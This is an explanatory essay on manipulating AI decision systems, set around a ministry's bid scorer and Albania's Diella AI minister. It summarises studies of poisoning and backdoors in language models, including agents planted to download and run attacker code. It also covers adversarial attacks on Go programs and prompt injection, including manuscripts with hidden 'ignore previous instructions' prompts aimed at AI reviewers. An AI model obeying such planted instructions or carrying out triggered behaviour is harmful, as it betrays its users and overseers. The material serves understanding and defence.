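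A median doesn't help if the genuine records are themselves inflated, for example because a cartel has overcharged the ministry for years. It also fails when most of the relevant records are false, which can happen in a small category of a large archive. If the ministry has only four past contracts for tunnels, adding five false ones makes the median price of a tunnel 5 million, even if the archive also holds thousands of genuine road contracts.

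### A case that no honest record covers

A backdoor exploits the most extreme form of the same weakness. The contractor who planted winning bids containing the phrase "delivery in the fullest sense" chose words that no honest bidder uses, so the system can learn about that phrase only from his fake bids.

The simple bid scorer shows what follows. Let x be 1 if a bid contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight on x. When training adjusts w, each bid pushes it by an amount proportional to

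(y − p) × x

where y is 1 if the archive records a win and 0 if it records a loss, and p is the system's current estimate. For an honest bid x is 0, so the push is zero. The planted bids all push w upwards. The ministry could add a million honest bids, and not one of them would push it back down. They would make the planted bids a smaller share of the archive, which may slow the rise, but nothing would oppose it. More honest data dilutes a false price, but it need not dilute a backdoor.

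A large language model uses the same parameters for many things at once, rather than a separate weight for each phrase, so training on ordinary text might disturb what it has learned about a trigger. Only an experiment can show how far the reasoning applies to such a model.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran what was then the largest experiment of this kind. They focused on *pretraining*, when a model learns to continue text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

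They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The researchers measured gibberish by its *perplexity*, which is roughly one divided by the probability of a typical token, so it is high for text that makes no sense. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet they worked about equally well on both.

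Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. On this evidence, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. Collecting more text therefore gives attackers more places to put their documents without requiring them to write many more.

The rarity of the trigger can explain why the attack worked about equally well on models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Souly and colleagues instead point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text, but that can't explain the result for models of the same size.

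A trigger's rarity helps explain why so few documents are enough, but it doesn't make the effect permanent. In another of their experiments, the researchers trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The behavior slowly faded when they continued training the model on clean text. Honest bids without the phrase could never have that effect on the bid scorer, but clean text can have it on a language model, presumably because the model uses shared parameters to process text with and without the trigger.

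In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones they needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 per cent, even as the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold.

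The 250-document result has several limits. Gibberish is a nuisance that a user would notice at once, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents. The largest model tested was also small compared with commercial systems. Above all, companies train a model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive that training. They state that they have not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

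### What survives later training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model and then train it on people's preferences, using either a reward model or direct preference optimisation (DPO). If an attacker has tampered only with the pretraining data, the data used in these later stages is clean.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether it cleans the model. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then gave them both fine-tuning and DPO. They tried to plant four behaviours:

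- writing gibberish after a trigger;
- repeating the user's private instructions after a trigger;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- favouring one product, or one false fact, over another, with no trigger at all.

Every attack measurably survived except the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor was the most durable, surviving even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. Some models produced gibberish for every prompt with the trigger but were indistinguishable from clean models without it. The planted preferences are also worrying because they can affect anyone who asks about the topic, not only people who know a trigger.

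Clean training did better against backdoors planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 90 of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or 2 per cent. This made the models comply more than 90 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. Clean preference training, by either method, then cut the rate to near zero.

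The backdoor survived if the attacker had also poisoned the preference data. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4 per cent of the refusal examples had no effect after direct preference optimisation (DPO) on clean data. When the attacker poisoned 0.5 per cent of those examples and 1 per cent of the preference pairs, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time. When the developers used a reward model instead, poisoning either stage alone did little, but poisoning both worked on all but the smallest model.

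Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training merely deactivates the backdoor. This slightly overstates their results, because the preference training was never clean in the successful attacks. In a closer test of the claim, they put a clean round of DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not return. Clean training may therefore protect against this kind of attack, although one test on one model isn't enough to be sure.

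The most serious result concerns agents, systems that take actions with tools as well as answering. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with at most 0.1 per cent poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could change that program at any time without changing the model again.

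One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in the victim's own work. The table shows the share of prompts on which the fully trained agent produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
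|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates look high because they count the best of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, about an 8 per cent chance of success on each attempt would produce a rate of 92.7 per cent. But an agent may encounter the same trigger many times, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

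These agents needed far more poison than the gibberish models did. A poison share of 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent still produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts with the rare string, but that figure comes from a single run. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in every set-up, but they lacked the resources to test this on models above 4 billion parameters.

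Later training seems to remove a planted behaviour best when it targets that behaviour directly. Refusal training removed compliance with harmful requests, and in a separate test by Souly and colleagues, training a model to answer German questions in English nearly stopped it from switching to German. Backdoors involving gibberish or strange file paths survived training on ordinary chat and safety examples, which have little to do with either.

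One result doesn't fit this pattern well. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences between companies such as Boeing and Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6. It shrank less in smaller models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for agents. Nobody can yet predict which planted behaviours will survive fine-tuning.

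### Looking for a backdoor

A ministry that buys a finished model can't inspect the data it was trained on, so it needs a way to test the model itself. In 2020 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI to develop such tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

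*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to notice. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's contests.

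Neither is adequate for today's large language models, and Reese and colleagues call this an unsolved security problem. There are too many possible texts to search. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences, and a trigger may also be a theme, a cue in another language or the course of a conversation. The trigger Sanderson and colleagues used was an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer, which a tester would have little reason to suspect.

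When a scanner detects a trojan, it has found a weakness, but not necessarily one that someone planted. A model that has mostly seen cows standing on grass may use the grass to recognise the cow, and anyone who learns this can exploit it. The programme's researchers found many such "natural" trojans, which behave much like planted ones. Both kinds need fixing. Attempts to remove a trojan can reduce the danger, but nobody can be sure afterwards that the model is free of trojans.

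In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks and defences under the same conditions. They found that a defence designed for one stage of training rarely stopped attacks at another. Attacks were also unreliable, and some that edit a model's weights worked on older models but not on newer ones. A method for carrying a backdoor from one language to another, reportedly near-perfect in larger models, failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

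Better tools will not find every backdoor if certain assumptions from cryptography hold, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If the input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and cryptographers assume that nobody can do that in a feasible time.

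A tester who could read the model's code might notice the checking step. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can see all the parameters and training data, but it works only for particular learning methods. These methods take random measurements of the input, then learn how to weigh them. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but chooses measurements that only look random.

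The trainer is the attacker in both proofs. If the ministry hires a contractor to train its scorer, no efficient test of the finished system can prove in every case that the contractor was honest. The ministry would have to supervise the training itself, including the source of the random numbers. The proofs don't show that an outsider could create an undetectable backdoor by adding documents, or that the same method could hide one in a large language model.

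### Who can write to the training data?

Most of these experiments began with the poison already in the training data. An outsider would first have to put it there, and could do so through the many web pages that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia by editing pages just before the site's regular snapshots.

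Graf and colleagues studied the comment sections of ordinary websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and simulated what would happen to comments planted there, without posting anything on a real site. They estimated the chance that planted text reaches a training set by multiplying three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The estimate multiplies three shares: the share of pages with comments, the share of planted comments that survived when a program extracted the plain text, and the share of those that then passed filters for format, language and quality. The result is 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final set would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which is possible with automated posting.

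The figure of 250 in that calculation comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues that used much longer documents, averaging 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would be enough. The estimate also relies on one public set of filters, and some sites may block automated posting in ways the simulation couldn't detect.

*Curation*, the cleaning and selection of training data, therefore removes most planted comments without detecting that they are malicious. Genuine comments passed the last set of filters at a similar rate, 7.2 per cent. The filters score whole pages for quality, so a harmful comment can get through on a good page. Some other steps block some attacks unintentionally. Advertisements don't reach the training text because the usual programs don't capture their content. When another model rewrote the text, a step some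 developers use, the gibberish attack disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

Checking the *provenance* of each piece of text, meaning where it came from and who could have changed it, would deal with the problem more directly. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what has been added. These checks would make an attack harder, but developers would lose some useful text and still have to trust the sites' owners. Smaller languages are harder to protect because an attacker can supply a larger share of the text in them.

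In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned their own models or worked with simulations, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. Counting known cases would not give a reliable answer either, because a well-made backdoor doesn't affect the model's behavior noticeably until someone uses the trigger. A developer who has seen no sign of poisoning therefore has little evidence that the model is free of it.

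The ministry's archive of 20,000 bids is easier to defend than the web. Only a few people can write to it, so the ministry can record who entered each bid and compare the entries with signed contracts and payments. A few hundred invented winners would have no matching payments. But if the ministry builds its scorer on a language model trained on the web, the scorer also depends on text the ministry has never seen. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run, which can stop a harmful action even if nobody finds the trigger.

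## Can someone manipulate a trained system's decisions?

Even if the ministry has checked its records and supervised the training, and its bid scorer has no backdoor, a bidder can still mislead the scorer through the bid itself, with an adversarial input or a prompt injection.

### Many small changes

If a bidder can change every input to the simple scorer by up to ε, the best plan is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. Every change then pushes the score up, so

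largest rise in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, s rises by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. That could take a bid from s = −0.5 to s = 0.5, raising its estimated chance of winning from 38 to 62 per cent. If every input runs from 0 to 1, each changes by at most 1 per cent of its range.

Accidental errors of the same size do far less damage, because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights are 0.1 in size and each input moves up or down at random by 0.01, the score typically shifts by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A system can therefore pass tests on thousands of slightly inaccurate bids and still be vulnerable to someone who chooses the direction of each change. The largest possible rise also depends on the number of inputs, and with only four it would be 0.004.

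Researchers first studied the problem in depth with images. Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misidentify a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) that these small changes add up across a picture's many inputs, which can number a million in a photograph. Large networks are not simple sums, but the paper argued that they behave enough like sums for this to happen.

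### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a system that is far better than people is also harder to fool. They used KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it, using about 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

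The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo already plays well above the level of the best humans. KataGo plays better when it examines more possible continuations before each move. When it examined 10 million per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before losing the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

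KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the newer versions, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: training on ring positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different network design. All three failed against newly trained adversaries. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81 per cent of games at one setting, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. Another adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 per cent.

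The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo examined more continuations. But most successful attacks were still variations on the ring, which human amateurs easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go partly because an attacker can only make legal moves, which should make defence easy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Even so, the experiments show that a program can play far better than people on average and still lose repeatedly to an opponent who looks for the positions it handles worst.

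### Why a document can give orders

A bidder who writes to a language model has many more options than a Go player, including giving the model instructions. The hand-written bid scorer reads a price as a number and cannot follow instructions. A language model receives its developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the bidder's document as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the same parameters process all of it.

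Developers train models to put the developer's instructions before the user's, and the user's before anything in outside material, as *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model can't ignore outside material, because the user wants an answer based on it. Some of that material also contains directions the user wants followed, such as notes on how to fill in a form. The model has to learn from examples which directions to follow, and it can get this wrong, like anything else it learns.

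Current AI models often distinguish instructions from data, so TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* overstates the problem when it explains prompt injection by saying that they cannot. The agent in that story recognised one hostile email and warned its owner. When an email was better disguised, the agent ran the hidden code before warning its owner.

### Papers with instructions for their reviewers

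Scientific journals and conferences ask reviewers whether a paper deserves publication, and some reviewers pass the work to a language model. In 2025, readers found that some authors had hidden instructions to these models in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts. Most told the model to ignore its previous instructions and write only a positive review. Others told it to recommend acceptance or specified which strengths to praise.

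It is less clear that these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried a simple one in a small test and found no clear benefit, because the model gave the paper a very high rating without it. That result is not reassuring, since a reviewer that praises papers anyway is of little use. But *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that a fixed hidden instruction raised AI reviewers' scores, and that an instruction refined by testing it on a substitute reviewer did so more reliably.

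### How often does prompt injection work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid this from the user in its reply. About 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not clearly more resistant.

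Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. But even a model with a low rate per attempt can be beaten in many scenarios. Entrants beat Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best record, in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Newer models do better on similar tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts: 2.0 per cent for its Claude Opus 5, 5.5 for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5 for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

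These results depend heavily on what the attacker wants. Gong and colleagues point out that many tests try to make a model abandon its task entirely, for example by printing an unrelated word. They compared such attacks with ones that ask for a nearly normal answer containing an error, such as an announcement that gives the wrong starting time, or a harmful addition. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks such as answering questions about a document or summarising it:

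| Model | Unrelated goal | Subtle error | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

The "subtle error" column is the most relevant to the ministry. A dishonest bidder wants the scorer to write an ordinary assessment and award 78 points instead of 71, not to print nonsense. Meta-SecAlign's developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection, but it still accepted a subtle error on more than a third of the tasks.

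The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers ran the other six models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked, and it agreed with human judges 91 to 93 per cent of the time. People who checked a sample of the supposed errors confirmed 91 per cent of them.

The attacker's skill also matters. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together and share notes, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agents always tried to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a model couldn't resist the attack just by recognising danger.

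When Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, a second copy resisted for 150 tries in 87 per cent of scenarios and for all 320 in 66 per cent. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 34 and 10 per cent, while GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted in only one scenario in a hundred. Weaker attackers almost never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, so a test with one of them would have made it look practically immune.

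Kurakin and colleagues work for Google DeepMind and tested no models from Anthropic or OpenAI. They also switched off the defences Google puts around its models, so these figures describe the models alone, not the products people use.

### What defences have gained

Testing a defence only against weak attacks can make it look safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get round a model's rules. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Two defences that emphasise the user's own instructions let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

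Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282. New attacks hijacked the copy trained on more attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the other copy in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. They then rewarded their attack tool for finding new kinds of trick and trained models to check that each action served the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against these models less than 0.5 per cent of the time, but attackers who kept revising their attempts still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the difficult tasks.

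Defences against known attacks have nevertheless improved a great deal. *AutoPI* (2026) found that a standard attack succeeded against Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 in 4.1 per cent of scenarios. It cites a rate of 30.7 per cent for an older, undefended model, though that figure comes from a different set-up.

Safeguards outside the model can help even more. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that such safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.5 per cent while it operated a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

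Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the benefit of safeguards varies with the setting. VentureBeat reports that when the earlier Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, safeguards only reduced the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted programming environment, the same model resisted every attempt without safeguards.

A defence can also stop a system from doing its work. One detector that Help Net Security describes discards any document it flags, and under one attack the agent it protected finished only 16 per cent of its real tasks. The ministry could not accept a scorer that discarded honest bids along with suspicious ones. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI peer review, describes a more selective method that compares the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page. This would catch white type on a white page, but not a visible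 instruction.

### People can be fooled too

People also fall for deception. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, even to someone who has just measured them. Fraudsters persuade experienced officials to pay false invoices. Some of the most successful strategies in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, such as offering rewards or threatening punishment, are also used by con artists. None of these studies gave people and models the same deceptive documents, so they don't show which is easier to fool overall.

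One advantage of attacking a machine rather than a person is the chance to try many times. A clerk who spots a forged letter will be suspicious of a similar one the next day, and may call the police, whereas a language model usually judges each document with no memory of earlier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test with very strong attacks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, those figures would be 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The real figures are lower, probably because the model is much harder to fool in some situations than in others, but repeated attempts still helped the attacker a great deal.

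Attackers can also develop an attack on one system and use it on another. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. People share some weaknesses too, including the illusion with the lines, but a fraudster has no exact copy of an official to practise on.

Machines also work much faster than people. An agent might read 1,000 hostile documents in a day, and another program can write them just as quickly. Anthropic reports that a single attempt on Opus 5 has a 0.2 per cent chance of success. At that rate, 1,000 documents would hijack the agent about twice on average.

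The ministry could slow attackers down by accepting only one version of each bid and keeping scores secret until the deadline, which would prevent repeated attempts on its scorer. But if it had built the scorer on a publicly available language model, a bidder could still make the first few hundred attempts on that model.

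## Is a machine official immune to bribery and favouritism?

A bidder who cannot fool the scorer might try paying somebody instead. The scorer itself has no bank account to receive a bribe, no cousin's building firm to favour, and no family for a gang to threaten. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, used this argument in September 2025 when he made an AI system called Diella (Albanian for "sun") the minister in charge of public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

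Rama likes to call Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody and it is hard to deal completely fairly. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports his argument that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals.

He is right that nobody can bribe or frighten the software in the ordinary sense. Whether this makes the tenders clean depends on how much of each decision the software makes and who controls it.

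### What Diella decides

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in El País (Uruguay). When Diella became a minister, it received no building, staff or budget. The decree that appointed the cabinet does not name Diella. It makes Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

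Rama described Diella's job more modestly than his slogan did, saying that it would process data and give quick answers but that the government was not handing over final decisions. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. They have since asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for its decisions.

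Diella seems to have made no such decisions so far. A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and the government had published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, called it "just a chatbot" and later told DW that there was still no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In September 2026 the head of the public procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished.

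*Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice from the Media and Information Agency, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci* reports that Diella has presented a reform of centralised purchasing in a video message.

Albania therefore has no record of tenders that a machine decided, so its experience can't confirm or refute Rama's promise. It is more useful as evidence about the people around such a machine.

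### The agency that built it

On 16 December 2025, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) announced an investigation into AKSHI's own purchasing. The agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors have examined 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that a criminal group and its allies in the agency chose winners in advance and inflated contract values.

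Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring companies through unlawful tender criteria. They also accuse two businessmen of intimidating rival firms into withdrawing their appeals. In August 2026 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, published its own investigation of the case. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises it, including the allegations that officials took kickbacks in cash hidden in wine boxes and that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

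A court ordered the seizure of the suspects' assets on 20 April 2026. Prosecutors valued the assets at more than €40 million, according to their notice, which is reproduced in 24 ore's *Sekuestrimi i pasurive të Agasit, Beqirajt e Karçanajt, SPAK njoftim zyrtar*.

These remain allegations. Prosecutors have charged both officials and several businessmen, but nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and later reports mention no trial or conviction. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone has misused Diella itself.

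The story that Diella, Albania's AI minister, was arrested for taking a bribe of 14 bitcoin is satire from the Croatian site NewsBar.hr, according to Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?*. Tirana Times reports that a portal called Pravda repeated it as news at least five times, a few weeks before the real investigation became public.

### Where the discretion goes

The economist Robert Klitgaard summed up the conditions for bribery in *Controlling Corruption* (1988) with a formula:

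corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability

He meant the formula as a rule of thumb. A bribe is worth paying when somebody controls something the briber wants, can choose who gets it, and is unlikely to have to explain the choice. A program that scores bids takes discretion away from the official who used to score them. But somebody still has to choose the program's scoring criteria, and that person now has discretion over every bid.

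The ministry's hand-written scorer, with its 60/25/15 split of points, shows how little that person needs to do. Suppose two firms bid for a road, with marks out of 100 on each criterion:

| | Price | Experience | Delivery | Total at 60/25/15 | Total at 55/30/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 40 | 70 | 80.5 | 77.5 |
| Firm B | 80 | 90 | 60 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Firm A wins under the original weights, but an official who expects these two bids can give the contract to Firm B by moving five points from price to experience. The program still calculates both totals correctly. The official can defend the change in public, because experience is a sensible thing to want in a road builder. A cruder method would be to add a minimum requirement that only Firm B meets.

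An honest scoring program would have stopped only some of the alleged AKSHI methods. It would prevent an official from marking up a favourite's bid by hand, but it would still apply criteria written to suit one company. Inflated contract values come from estimates that officials make before any bid arrives, so scoring the bids correctly wouldn't fix them, although a program that compared the estimates with similar purchases might flag the worst ones. The alleged threats were aimed at competitors. A machine that can't be intimidated doesn't protect a kidnapped businessman, and if he withdraws his appeal, it has no complaint to consider.

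Other people gain discretion too. Whoever maintains the archive can corrupt its data, and a person with access to the system can show a friend the other bids. Someone must also be able to overrule the program when it is plainly wrong, and that person is a target for bribery.

Automation may also put these powers in fewer hands. If 50 officials each award contracts worth €1 million, a briber who wants all the work has to corrupt 50 people, any of whom might report him. If one automated scorer awards all the contracts, he needs to corrupt only the person who sets its weights, and can afford to offer that person far more. An honest government can watch one person more closely than 50, but this helps only if the government wants to watch. AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, and Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that without integrity in the system that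 deploys it, AI could become a black box that centralises power.

### What automation can gain

Automation can still help against corruption, as it has in Albania. Albanians used to bribe clerks to issue documents quickly or give them appointments. The state has eliminated this kind of bribe by letting people apply online, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a *New York Times* report. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* likewise credits the e-Albania site with reducing face-to-face dealings with officials, though neither article gives figures.

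Automation suits issuing birth certificates because the task involves little judgement. A citizen is either entitled to a certificate or not, and the clerk's only real power was to make applicants wait. But choosing a road builder requires somebody to decide what a good road builder is, so removing the clerk leaves most of the discretion in place.

Evidence from procurement is mixed but encouraging. In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues (2016) studied public works in India and Indonesia, where regions moved their tenders online at different times. Electronic tendering makes it easier for distant firms to learn about contracts and gives officials fewer chances to meet bidders in person. The researchers found no evidence that governments paid less, but they did find better roads in India, shorter delays in Indonesia, and more winners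 from outside the region. They did not measure bribes, and officials still ran the tenders. The gain seems to have come mainly from letting better firms compete, which did not require replacing officials with a machine.

A program can also keep a better record than a committee. It can log each bid, the weights used to score it, every change to those weights, and the name of anyone who overruled a result. An auditor could then rerun the road tender with last month's weights and see that Firm A would have won. She couldn't test a committee's decision this way to find out whether the chairman's dislike of a bidder changed the result.

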